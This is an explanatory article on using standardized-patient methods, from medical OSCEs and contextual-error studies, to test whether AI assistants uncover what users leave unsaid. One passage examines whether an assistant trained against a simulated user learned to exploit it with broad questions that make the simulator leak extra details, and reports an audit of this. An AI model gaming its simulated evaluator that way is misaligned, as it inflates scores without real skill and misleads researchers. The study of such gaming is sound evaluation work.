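# Standardized patient methods for testing whether AI assistants uncover what users leave unsaid

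## Standardized patients and what they can test

A standardized patient is a person trained to play a patient case the same way for every examinee. Medical schools use standardized patients for teaching and exams, and licensing bodies in several countries have used them to help decide who may practice. The player learns a script that covers what is wrong, how it started, what the patient is afraid of, and which of these things to hold back until asked. The examinee conducts what looks like an ordinary consultation, and an observer or the player scores it. *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions* (Boulet, Smee and colleagues, 2009) explains that examinees who interview the same player about the same complaint get the same history, provided they ask for it.

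That proviso is why the method matters outside medicine. People's requests to AI assistants leave out things the assistant needs to know. A hidden intent is a goal, worry, constraint or circumstance that the opening request does not state and that should change the help given. Elicitation means getting the user to disclose it through conversation, as opposed to guessing it or reading it in a record. To test elicitation, researchers need a user who has something to disclose and discloses it under the same conditions every time. They have borrowed the medical schools' solution and built simulated users, which are people or, more often, language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that play the user's part.

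### From one actor to a licensing exam

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, trained the first standardized patient in 1963. UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea to his time as a chief resident in New York, under a physician who watched every student work up a patient from beginning to end because nobody else was watching them. Later, Barrows managed the patients for a neurology board exam. One of them, annoyed by a hostile examiner, confessed to having "fixed" the man by moving an abnormal reflex to the other side of the body, which showed that a patient could fake a neurological sign. Then, while filming a neurological examination with an artist's model, Barrows realized he could teach the model to be the patient.

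Rose McWilliams played "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis modeled on a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. McWilliams learned to simulate the patient's paralysis, reflexes, patchy loss of sensation and blindness in one eye, as well as her anxiety. Barrows also gave her a checklist of specific actions, so that she could record whether each student had done them.

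Many of Barrows's colleagues hated his use of simulated patients. One commented, "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School," and deans around the country complained. Hosts who invited him to lecture on neurology often asked him to leave the simulated patients out. Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson published an article on the technique in 1964, and Barrows sent it to every school that had complained.

Barrows had found a way to present the same patient twice. In the traditional clinical exam, each student saw a few real patients, usually with two examiners, and different students saw different patients. Ronald Harden, first in Glasgow and then in Dundee, addressed this "luck of the draw" by sending every student around the same circuit of short, timed tasks. Gleeson (2026), a participant with a stake in the story, gives the dates in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*.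 Harden and his Glasgow colleagues published a preliminary report in 1975. The first full exam ran in Dundee in June 1977, when the surgeons put more than 100 final-year students through 20 stations in a morning. The name, objective structured clinical examination or OSCE, first appeared in print in January 1979.

*Taking Standardized Patient-Based Examinations to the Next Level* (Petrusa, 2004) reports that the first circuits had patients at only one or two of their ten or more stations, and that circuits with a patient at every station arrived in the mid-1980s. These all-patient circuits changed who did the scoring. In an internal medicine course with 17 patients and 68 students at a time, faculty would have had to observe 1,156 encounters per round. They could not, so the organizers had the people playing the patients complete the checklists.

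Licensing bodies adopted the format in the 1990s. Canada's authorities had been receiving complaints about doctors who had passed the written tests, and in 1992 the country added a 20-station OSCE to its qualifying exam. Boulet and colleagues report 401 candidates that year and 3,481 in 2007. The United States began requiring such an exam for graduates of foreign medical schools in 1998 and for its own graduates in 2004. Within about four years, the main American exam had produced more than 1.4 million encounters between examinees and standardized patients. The United States has since dropped that exam, but Britain still runs a similar one.

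### One station, step by step

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, sets the British exam, PLAB 2, for doctors who trained abroad. The exam has 16 eight-minute scenarios and takes around three hours, according to the GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?*. Each scenario is a case, meaning one scripted situation with an opening request, hidden facts and rules for answering. In a clinical exam, examiners call a case a station.

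In the GMC's *A sample OSCE station*, the candidate begins outside a closed room, with 90 seconds to read the instructions on the wall. The candidate plays a junior doctor in general practice who must assess and manage James Horton, aged 45, who has telephoned about a pain in his head. The candidate gets no other information.

After the start is announced, the candidate goes in, reads out a name and number so that the examiner can mark the right person, and begins the consultation. The role player presents the complaint, and the candidate has to ask about everything else: where the pain is, how long it lasts, what triggers it, whether Horton has injured his head or takes any medication, how much he drinks, and how he sleeps. The candidate also has to find out what is worrying him. A candidate who learns all this should identify possible migraine and suggest what to do about it.

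The examiner mostly stays silent and marks how well the candidate gathers information, manages the problem and deals with the person. After six minutes, an announcement tells the candidate that two minutes remain. At the next announcement the candidate must leave, even in mid-sentence, and has 90 seconds to reach the next door and read the next instructions, as the narrator explains in the GMC's *What can you expect at PLAB Part 2 transcript*. Other exams follow the same sequence but use different scorers. In Canada, physicians score from inside the room, while in the American exam the standardized patients scored nearly everything.

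A role player's brief can be very short. For one station in Harden's structured exam of the 1970s, it ran to about ten sentences. The player took the part of Elizabeth Henderson, a 23-year-old nurse with asthma since childhood. Henderson used an inhaler, smoked 10 to 15 cigarettes a day, and had come into the hospital the day before, unable to get her breath. Students took her history, then moved to the next station and answered questions about what they had learned, with no chance to go back. All 33 students knew about the inhaler, but only 11 knew how much she smoked. The other 22 had either never asked or not remembered the answer, though it was in the brief.

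### What a written question gives away

In a written exam, Elizabeth Henderson's case would read something like "A 23-year-old nurse with asthma, who smokes 10 to 15 cigarettes a day, arrives with acute breathlessness", followed by a question about the diagnosis or the next step. All 33 students would have known that she smoked, because the examiner would have told them.

This is true of fixed questions in general, and better drafting cannot fix it, because a written question must contain the facts its answer depends on if it is to have a defensible right answer. *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, is based on the same observation, that anyone with enough knowledge can answer a medical exam question from its wording alone. Someone has already elicited the facts and discarded the irrelevant ones. Asking "What would you ask next?" instead does test something, but the examinee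 then knows that a question is wanted and never has to deal with the reply.

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a test called CRAFT-MD to examine how much language models' performance on written medical exams depended on being given the facts. They used 2,000 written case descriptions, or vignettes, 1,800 of them from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A language model played the patient, using the vignette to answer questions in lay terms. The model under test played the doctor and was instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history until it was confident of a diagnosis. Another model graded the diagnosis.

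The researchers ran each case in four forms. The doctor model got the full vignette, held a conversation with the patient, got a one-paragraph summary of what the patient had disclosed in that conversation, or got only the patient's opening description with no follow-up. They ran each form with and without four answer choices. GPT-4, the strongest text model in the study, diagnosed the following shares of cases correctly:

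| What GPT-4 had to work from | With four answer choices | Without choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points when it had to ask for the facts, and the three other models compared in this way lost accuracy too. Gathering the facts from each conversation into one paragraph (the summary row) recovered about four of those points with answer choices and almost none without them, so little of the loss comes from difficulty keeping track of facts scattered over many turns. Most of it comes from the difference between what the vignette contained and what the patient disclosed. Some of that difference is vocabulary, because every vignette used technical medical language and the simulated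 patient seldom did, and "vesicular rash" points to a diagnosis more directly than "blisters". But the models also failed to ask some relevant questions. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations on skin disease judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of them, and GPT-3.5 in 31%.

The columns show that the written exam also provides information through its answer options, which patients don't bring to a consultation. Given the same full vignette, GPT-4 scored 82.0% with the four options and 48.6% without them.

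In Harvard Catalyst's *How Good Are AI ‘Clinicians’ at Medical Conversations?*, Johri said that exam questions assume "all relevant information is presented clearly and concisely", often with buzzwords that simplify the diagnosis.

Newer systems have replaced all the models in that study, so its percentages don't show what a current assistant can do. Researchers still use the test. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports the same drop on neurosurgery board questions, and *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a medical model in simulated clinics, uses CRAFT-MD as an outside check on the result.

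The gap also appears in newer models. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, mostly smaller models and none a flagship, on 1,000 published hospital cases in OSCE form. All seven scored lower when they had to conduct the encounter than when they received the whole case, by 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna fell from 83.9% to 47.4%, counting partly correct diagnoses as successes.

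The same researchers then tested directly where the loss comes from. They took the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, removed its diagnoses, and asked each of the other models to diagnose from there. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose to 56.3%, roughly level with GLM 5.3 Flash itself. The models' medical knowledge had not changed, so the gains came from the better transcripts. However, the doctor in this test also orders scans and blood tests, so the loss includes failures to order the right tests as well as failures to ask the patient. It therefore overstates the failure of elicitation alone by an unknown amount.

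The main reason to use a language model as the patient is cost. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) describes trained actors and structured scoring as the straightforward way to assess a medical AI system, but too expensive to repeat each time a developer changes something. Johri and colleagues report that their setup completed 10,000 conversations in two to three days, whereas human players would have needed about 500 hours of acting.

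### The resignation letter

The method also applies to non-medical requests, which make up most of what people ask of AI assistants. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant to write a resignation letter and mentions in passing that "the permit paperwork is a pain too". They do not say that their right to stay in the country depends on the job.

A courteous, well-formatted letter would meet the request as worded, but the user could lose their home by sending it. The hidden intent here is the circumstance that the user's residence is tied to their job. The remark about paperwork is a cue, a visible hint of what is hidden. If the assistant follows up by asking what kind of permit it is, that question is a probe.

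The written version of this case would be "A worker whose residence permit depends on their employer wants to resign. What should they consider first?" A good answer would show some knowledge of immigration rules, but not whether the model would notice half a sentence about paperwork in a request for a letter.

The case also tests whether the assistant notices, without being told, that there is something to find out. CRAFT-MD does not test this, because its doctor model had instructions to ask questions. A doctor on the phone to James Horton likewise knows that the job is to take a history. The assistant in this case has only a user's request for a letter.

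To turn this situation into a test, a designer must decide what the user is hiding and write a disclosure rule that sets out what the user volunteers, what the user reveals only when asked, and what kind of question is needed. The designer must also choose who or what plays the user, and how far the player may stray from the script. One resignation letter is a single case, so the designer needs to know how many more are needed for a meaningful score. Either a person or a judge, meaning a language model, must score the conversations, by checklist or by overall impression. The assistant may be able to tell that it is being tested, and the designer has to decide whether that matters. The designer also needs some evidence that an assistant that does well with the simulated user will do well with a real one.

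## What users hold back, and when a question is worth asking

A designer who turns the resignation letter into a test case has to decide why the user leaves out the residence permit. The user may not realize that it matters, may be afraid to bring it up, or may have decided to keep it private. The assistant sees the same request in each case, but a question that works on a forgetful user may get nothing from a frightened one. "Hidden intent" covers at least five different things, and a question can bring out only some of them.

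### Five kinds of hidden intent

The easiest omission to deal with is a detail the user forgot to give or assumed the assistant already had. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting the payment to go out at the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot pays immediately from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. A question about the date or the account would have prevented this, because the customer knows the answer and has no reason to withhold it.

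A user can also state a request completely but leave out the goal behind it. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle unstated requirements, a user turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. The user wants quiet but may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. An assistant can learn this by asking about the goal ("Should anyone still be able to reach you?"), but not by asking about the setting itself, such as how long to leave it on.

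Some users knowingly leave something out because they are ashamed of it or afraid of the consequences. Suppose someone asks for help with a household budget and doesn't mention a gambling debt. If the assistant asks, "Do you have any other debts?", they may say no, but they may tell the truth when asked a different question, or the same one later in the conversation.

A concealed purpose is harder to deal with. Suppose a user asks how to locate a phone and says they keep losing theirs, but the phone is their partner's. They are hiding the purpose because stating it would get them a refusal, so if the assistant asks about it, they will only repeat the cover story. If the assistant learns the truth, it will probably be from something else, such as a later question about whether the phone's owner gets a notification.

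Finally, the user may not have formed the preference yet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant reasonably asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. The user realizes only after several more turns that they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

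### Preferences that form during the conversation

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the work on clarifying questions assumes that users have well-defined intents that they have simply not stated. A conventional script for the essay case would contain the line "tone: restrained but personally revealing", to be revealed when the assistant asked about tone. The assistant would then earn credit for a question that the real user could not have answered. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly complain in *When to Act, When to Wait* that tests treat the user's goal as fixed, when people often do not fully understand their own needs.

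DiscoverLLM, the training method that Kim and colleagues propose, uses a different kind of simulated user. They start from a finished work, such as a story, and have a language model list the requirements it meets. The model then makes the requirements more and more general and arranges them in a tree. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". The simulated user starts with only the most general requirements and cannot ask for anything further down the tree. If the assistant writes a draft with a cat in it, or asks a question that raises the idea of a cat, the user discovers that requirement and can state it from then on. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help the user discover it. Near misses do bring the user closer to discovering a requirement, by showing them something they don't want.

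Asking these simulated users clarifying questions could lower a model's discovery score. When the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to help users discover what they wanted, its score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions the users could not answer. Qwen3-8B, given the same instruction, offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training with the simulated user raised that score to 45.2%.

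The simulator's rules make open questions fail, so these scores don't measure how often real people can't answer them. Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 7 out of 10, against 78% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with the instruction. With roughly 25 people per group, a six-point gap amounts to one or two people. The users' comments are more informative than the ratings. Some users of the instructed model felt it "wasted time" before starting, while some users of the trained one felt it anticipated what they wanted.

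Even this simulated user has a fixed goal, because the tree comes from an existing work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form a preference during the conversation, under the assistant's influence, and that people change their minds, which their simulated users never do. A test designer can avoid a script that gives the user a ready answer, but would still need a way to score a conversation that could reasonably have had several outcomes.

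### When a hidden intent is recoverable

A fair test should not penalize an assistant for missing something it had no way to find out. *π-BENCH* (2026), a test of personal assistants that work on long projects, therefore uses only "recoverable" hidden intents. These are absent from the opening request, but the assistant can infer them from the available evidence, such as earlier sessions and files, or obtain them with a targeted question. The rules for writing the cases also require that each intent affect the task and be specific enough to score, which excludes intents such as "make it better".

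The benchmark has 100 tasks and 524 hidden intents, spread over five simulated users, among them a law trainee and a pharmacist. A language model plays the user and, after each of the assistant's turns, checks which intents the assistant has dealt with and assigns one of three labels to each intent. "Completed" means the assistant acted correctly without being told. "Inferred", confusingly, means the assistant asked a question aimed at that intent and the user answered. Asking "anything else?" does not count. "Provided" means the assistant did neither and the user had to volunteer the information. The proactivity score is the share of intents labeled "completed" or "inferred", with equal credit for each.

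Nine leading models from the spring of 2026 each resolved 44% to 63% of the intents without asking and only 8% to 12% by asking. Users had to volunteer the rest. Qwen3.6 Plus acted correctly without asking more often than any other model, and it earned about 86% of its credit that way. When the researchers removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, the proactivity scores of three models fell by an average of 9.5 points. *π-BENCH* therefore measures how well assistants use records more than how well they question people, and a model could score highly on it while being poor at elicitation.

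The definition of "recoverable" runs into trouble with three kinds of case.

Some users would lie if asked. If a user hides that a phone belongs to their partner, the assistant can recover that fact only if the conversation contains enough evidence to infer the real owner. But the user's hidden purpose should change the help they get whether or not the assistant can discover it. Recoverability is therefore a sensible rule for deciding what to score, but a poor guide to what users hide. Designers often exclude liars from their tests. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, includes a quality check that fails a simulated user for lying or for withholding known facts. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) introduces deliberately difficult users, but still requires them to convey everything the task needs. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*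 (2026) calls the tendency of simulated users to be more cooperative than real ones "benevolence bias".

Another is a user who is entitled to privacy. If a medical diagnosis appears in the user's files, the definition counts it as recoverable, even if the user doesn't want the assistant to bring it up. *π-BENCH* itself warns that an agent that infers too much may expose or misuse private context. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) sets a useful limit in its travel-planning test. The simulated user has a profile of interests and habits, but the assistant is supposed to uncover only the preferences that are relevant to the current request. In the resignation case, the assistant needs to know whether leaving the job affects the user's right to stay in the country, but not why the user moved there. A fair script would also let the user decline to answer without marking the assistant down for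 the missing fact.

The remaining case is a correct guess. An assistant that adds a paragraph about work permits to every resignation letter will help this user without having noticed anything. Remembering the permit from a conversation last month is more impressive, but it still isn't elicitation. *π-BENCH* gives full credit for acting correctly without asking, which is right if the aim is to spare the user effort. A test of elicitation has to count guesses separately, for example by running the same cases with no questions allowed and measuring how much the assistant still gets right.

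### What a question is worth

If assistants asked about everything a user might have left out, nobody would use them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s to this problem. A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the help by more than the question costs the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as follows:

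> V(a | h) = E over o [ max over y of E( U(y) | h, a, o ) ] − max over y of E( U(y) | h )

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, and *y* is the help the assistant finally gives. *U(y)* is how good that help is for the user, and *E* is an average weighted by probability. The first term is the average value, across the possible answers, of the best help the assistant could give after hearing each one. The second term is the value of the best help it can give now. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty, *c*, for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or stops asking and acts if no question has a net value above zero.

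Suppose that, after the remark about permit paperwork, the assistant estimates a 10% chance that the user's residence depends on the job. It can write the letter alone or with advice about permits, which is clutter for most people. The scores below are invented.

| What the assistant does | Residence doesn't depend on job (90%) | Residence depends on job (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a plain letter | 10 | −50 | 4.0 |
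| Adds advice about permits | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to add the advice, which scores 6.4 on average. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it can choose the better option in either case and score 10. The question is therefore worth 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. If we subtract 1 for the user's effort in reading and answering it, the net value is 2.6, so the assistant should ask.

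The remark about paperwork is the cue that makes the question worth asking. If the chance fell to 1% without it, the plain letter would average 9.4, and an answer could add only 0.6. That is less than the points lost by asking, so the assistant should just write the letter.

The user's reasons for silence also change the result. In the example with a 10% chance that the permit is at stake, if a user whose residence depends on the job is frightened and admits it only half the time, a "no" still leaves about a 5% chance that the permit is at stake. The value of the question drops from 3.6 to 0.6, and the assistant does better to add the advice without asking. If such a user would always deny it, the question is worth nothing because the answer carries no information. An assistant that believed the denial would do harm, because it would switch to the plain letter and its average would fall from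 6.4 to 4. A question about a preference the user has not formed is also worthless if the only possible answer is "I don't know".

Asking is less valuable when mistakes are easy to fix. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to conversations in which the user can correct the assistant after it acts, and finds that asking first often adds nothing. An essay in the wrong tone takes the user a minute to fix, but a resignation letter is hard to take back once the employer has it.

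The value of a question also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Either answer might settle something the request left open, but the wood probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalog. On a household planning task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and the method asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

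In both systems, a language model has to generate possible facts about the user, as well as the probabilities and scores that the formula needs. If the model never generates the possibility that the user is on a work permit, the assistant will assign no value to asking about it, even if its calculations are correct.

### Training an assistant to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues tested whether an assistant can learn which questions are valuable. To know exactly what the user had left out, they started with complete requests, in this case very detailed descriptions of photographs, and removed parts of them. A language model split each description into at least 20 details and rated the importance of each. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details, with important ones more likely to be hidden, and another model rewrote the rest as a short request for an image.

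In one case, the request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It left out eight details, including that the sign showed a black horse and buggy, that the horse and buggy faced right, and that the sky was blue. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description before writing its own. A judge then checked which of the hidden details appeared in the assistant's description, and the score was the share that did.

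The simulated user had to answer truthfully and reveal only what the assistant asked for. If a question covered several specific things, the user had to answer only the most relevant one. If the question was completely open, the user had to reply, "Ask me about one specific thing."

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as the assistant by trial and error. It made 32 attempts at each request, and the training reinforced what it did in the attempts that recovered more than the average. One version trained with a patient user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user who could stop answering at any point. Neither version needed recorded human conversations.

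On 78 new cases, with a patient user and one question allowed per hidden detail, the results were as follows:

| Assistant | Details recovered with questions | Details recovered without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.7% | 14.8% |
| Trained with patient user | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Trained with impatient user | 76.4% | 18.2% |

The right-hand column controls for guessing. Training barely changed the scores in that column, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the assistants learned by asking. Training with an impatient user had no clear benefit, even when the user in the test was also impatient (65.9% recovered, against 69.1% for the assistant trained with the patient user). When the trained assistants could decide how many questions to ask, they tended to ask too few and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points less on average.

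An assistant trained this way might learn to exploit the simulated user instead of asking good questions, for example by finding broad wording that makes the language model playing the user reveal several details at once. The researchers therefore had a judge audit 667 of the simulated user's answers to each trained assistant. With the assistant trained with the patient user, the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the details it revealed. The assistant had asked for 18% of them specifically and for 81% by topic, naming the thing but not the property. The researchers take this as a sign that the assistant got most of the details through its questions rather than by exploiting the simulated user.

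However, 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, although the script allowed only one. Broad questions therefore drew out more than they should have. The audit did not cover the untrained assistant, so it cannot show how much of the 50-point improvement came from these extra details. The same model also played the user and served as the judge.

The trial with real people helps here because people don't share a language model's particular weaknesses. In a preregistered study, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, one at a time, up to 15. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the one trained on the patient user, in random order. The researchers offered a bonus for close matches.

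Participants got better results from the trained assistant while answering fewer questions, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90 for the untrained one. The researchers scored the participant's opening request and the assistant's final description on their similarity to a complete description of the photograph, where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose by 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. For the images themselves, the gains were 0.016 and 0.009. These improvements are small, but they persisted in every version of the analysis.

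The saving in effort is less clear. Rounds with the trained assistant were faster, at 440 seconds against 534, because people answered fewer questions, and the difference disappears after adjusting for the number answered. People also read and wrote more overall, 267 words against 195, because the trained assistant's questions were longer and drew longer answers. Many of the questions were broad prompts of the form "What specific details should be included in...?", a style that the simulated user's leak would have rewarded and that evidently works on people too.

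The simulated impatient user stopped at random, whatever the assistant asked, but Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough. That would explain why the participants answered fewer of the better questions. It may also explain why practice with the impatient user did not help.

This study covers only one of the five kinds of hidden intent, the missing detail. Participants could see the photograph throughout, so they knew what they wanted, and they had no reason to be ashamed of it or lie about it. The researchers acknowledge that real users often have less settled preferences. The trial also did not test the decision whether to ask, because the assistant asked a question every turn until the participant stopped it. An image also has many details of similar importance. The hidden details in the caution-sign case had weights from 0.5 to 0.9,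 whereas in the resignation case one fact outweighs everything else in the letter.

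## Clinical cases built around hidden context

Medicine has a close counterpart to the resignation letter. A man tells a new doctor that his asthma is getting worse, and the doctor follows the guideline for worsening asthma and prescribes a higher dose of his inhaled steroid. But the man has lost his job and has been skipping doses because he can't afford the inhaler he already has, so the new prescription won't help him.

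Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, named this kind of failure a "contextual error" in *Contextualizing medical decisions to individualize care* (2004). The clinician gives care that would suit most patients with the condition but overlooks something in this patient's life that should have changed it. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) defines a patient's context as everything relevant to care that lies outside the patient's skin, including behavior. For example, dementia can be part of the context of diabetes because it affects whether the patient remembers to take insulin.

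Weiner and Alan Schwartz, a cognitive psychologist at the same university, built standardized patient cases in which the patient hints at such a circumstance but explains it only if the doctor asks. Their studies are the closest clinical precedent for testing whether an AI assistant finds a hidden intent.

### Four steps and how each can fail

In *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) divide the task of adapting care to a patient's circumstances into four steps. The clinician notices a cue, asks about it, learns of a circumstance that matters, and adjusts the plan. For example, a clinician notices that a patient's diabetes is out of control, asks what has changed, and learns that failing eyesight makes it hard for the patient to draw up insulin. The clinician then prescribes prefilled syringes.

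Recordings of real visits at Chicago-area veterans' hospitals contain failures at every step. Weiner's team collected examples in a quality report, which the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2015) attached to a letter about the project. One patient had missed 13 of his last 24 appointments, and the doctor didn't ask why. A recording can't show whether the doctor overlooked the missed appointments or noticed them and said nothing, so in practice researchers score the first two steps together, by whether the clinician asked.

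Another doctor asked a man with poorly controlled diabetes whether he was taking his medications as prescribed. He replied that he sometimes skipped his insulin. This was a second cue, but the doctor did not ask why he skipped doses. In a third visit, the doctor learned that the patient had missed appointments because he had started school, but missed the last step, which was to look for clinic hours that fitted the school schedule.

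One visit in the report involved a patient who was taking his insulin irregularly because he had instructions to take it with food and couldn't afford food. The doctor found this out by asking and referred him to a social worker.

Some cues have no hidden circumstance behind them. A patient who refuses a flu shot may simply not want one, and then the doctor has nothing to adjust. In the 2013 study, Weiner and colleagues confirmed a relevant circumstance behind only 208 of 548 cues. A good test therefore needs some cases in which the cue is a false alarm. Otherwise, an examinee can score well by assuming that every cue matters.

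### The pilot with residents

In *Evaluating Physician Performance at Individualizing Care* (2007), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues tried out three cases on 54 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. Each case had four versions: one plain, one with a hidden medical complication, one with a hidden contextual complication, and one with both.

The researchers first had to show that the hidden circumstance should change the care. They gave 16 other physicians full scripts, with nothing held back, and asked how each would manage the patient. They revised the scripts until physicians who read the same version agreed with one another and disagreed with those who read a different one. In the final round, every physician who read a contextual version proposed a different plan from those who read the plain one.

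*Defining and Exposing Contextual Errors in Medical Decision Making*, a conference abstract by Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, reports that 57% of the residents made medical errors and 60% made contextual errors. The medical errors all happened because the residents had not obtained the critical fact. In 56% of the contextual errors, however, the resident had learned about the patient's circumstances but still followed the standard plan.

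### 399 visits to 111 internists

The main study, *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care* (2010), sent unannounced standardized patients to 111 experienced internists at 14 practices in Chicago and Milwaukee. The doctors had agreed to see up to four actors over 18 months but did not know when they would come. Eight actors, two for each case, booked appointments as new patients and carried hidden recorders. Most doctors saw all four cases, each in a different version. In most of their replies afterward, the doctors said the patient had seemed real, and suspecting that a patient was an actor had no measurable effect on the results.

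In every version, the patient mentioned or displayed the same two cues:

| Patient | Medical cue and what it may indicate | Contextual cue and what it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Man in his forties with worsening asthma | Wakes up wheezing or coughing at night: acid reflux | "Things have been tough since I lost my job": can't afford his inhaler |
| Woman of 47 awaiting a hip replacement | Weight gain, constipation and heavy periods: underactive thyroid | Wants to take better care of her son: he is severely disabled and depends on her completely |
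| Diabetic man of 59 who nearly fainted twice after an insulin increase | Pounding in his chest: irregular heartbeat | "It's hard for me to keep numbers straight": can't work out his own doses |
| Man of 72 losing weight | Seems depressed: depression | Seems poor and possibly homeless: not getting enough food |

The two versions of the asthma case differed only in the patient's answers, so the doctor had to ask to tell them apart. In the plain version, a doctor who asked about money learned that the man had insurance through his wife's plan and could afford his medication. In the contextual version, the doctor learned that he couldn't take it daily because of the cost.

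Trained coders listened to the recordings and gave credit for any question that followed up on a cue. "How has it been tough for you?" counted, as did asking directly whether the patient could afford the medication, but "I'm sorry to hear that" did not. Weiner told Moyer (2010), in *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care*, that doctors often respond with that kind of sympathy. A judge scoring an AI assistant needs the same rule, because sympathy can be mistaken for attention to the cue.

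The internists probed 51% of the contextual cues (remarks about jobs, sons and numbers) and 63% of the medical ones. These averages overstate how observant they were, because in the complicated versions the actor could answer "Any other problems?" with a further remark about the hidden problem, and the doctor could earn credit by following up that remark. In the plain version, without this help, the doctors probed 32% of the contextual cues and 53% of the medical ones.

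The coders then compared each doctor's plan with a list of errors fixed in advance. Increasing the asthma patient's dose without considering the cost was an error in the contextual version, for example. The shares of visits with appropriate care were:

| Version of the case | Appropriate care |
|---|---|
| Plain | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Contextual complication | 22% |
| Both complications | 9% |

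Asking was usually necessary for good care but far from sufficient. Contextual complications were present in 185 visits, including those that also had a medical complication. Doctors planned appropriate care in 24 of the 120 visits where they uncovered the contextual complication, and in 2 of the 65 where they didn't. In 96 of the 159 visits without an appropriate plan (60%), the doctor had uncovered the complication.

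This is close to the pilot's 56%. But the larger study doesn't support the pilot's suggestion that medical errors were different. In the pilot, they came entirely from not uncovering the complication, whereas in the larger study, 94 of the 146 failures (64%) in visits with a medical complication came after the doctor had uncovered it. The internists were poor at using either kind of information. Visits with both complications count in both totals, and they lower the success rates because the plan had to deal with two problems.

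Doctors' odds of probing a contextual cue rose by about 5% for each additional minute they spent with the patient, but visit length showed no effect on the quality of the plan.

Every complicated visit gave the doctor an opportunity to make a serious mistake. Most real visits don't, so the 22% doesn't mean that doctors fail most of their patients. Weiner later put the rate of contextual errors at about 15% of real medical encounters. The actors were also all new patients, and a doctor who had known the asthma patient for years might have noticed that something had changed.

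More seriously, the researchers acknowledge that the contextual hints may have been too subtle. The 16 physicians had confirmed that the hidden facts should change the plan, but nobody had checked whether a reasonable doctor would follow up on the hints. A woman who says she looks forward to taking better care of her son, for example, may sound like any parent. The low probing rates could therefore partly reflect how the hints were written. Subtle hints don't explain the 96 failures in which the doctor had already learned the hidden fact.

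The method also has a practical drawback. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs complained that the actors had taken appointments and laboratory time from real veterans. Testing an AI assistant uses computing time instead.

### Errors that leave a good record

Ordinary quality checks would have missed most of these failures. If a doctor misses the job loss, the record shows that a patient with worsening asthma received a stronger prescription, and a reviewer would approve. In *Uncharted territory*, Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues estimated the cost of the errors in the 399 visits.

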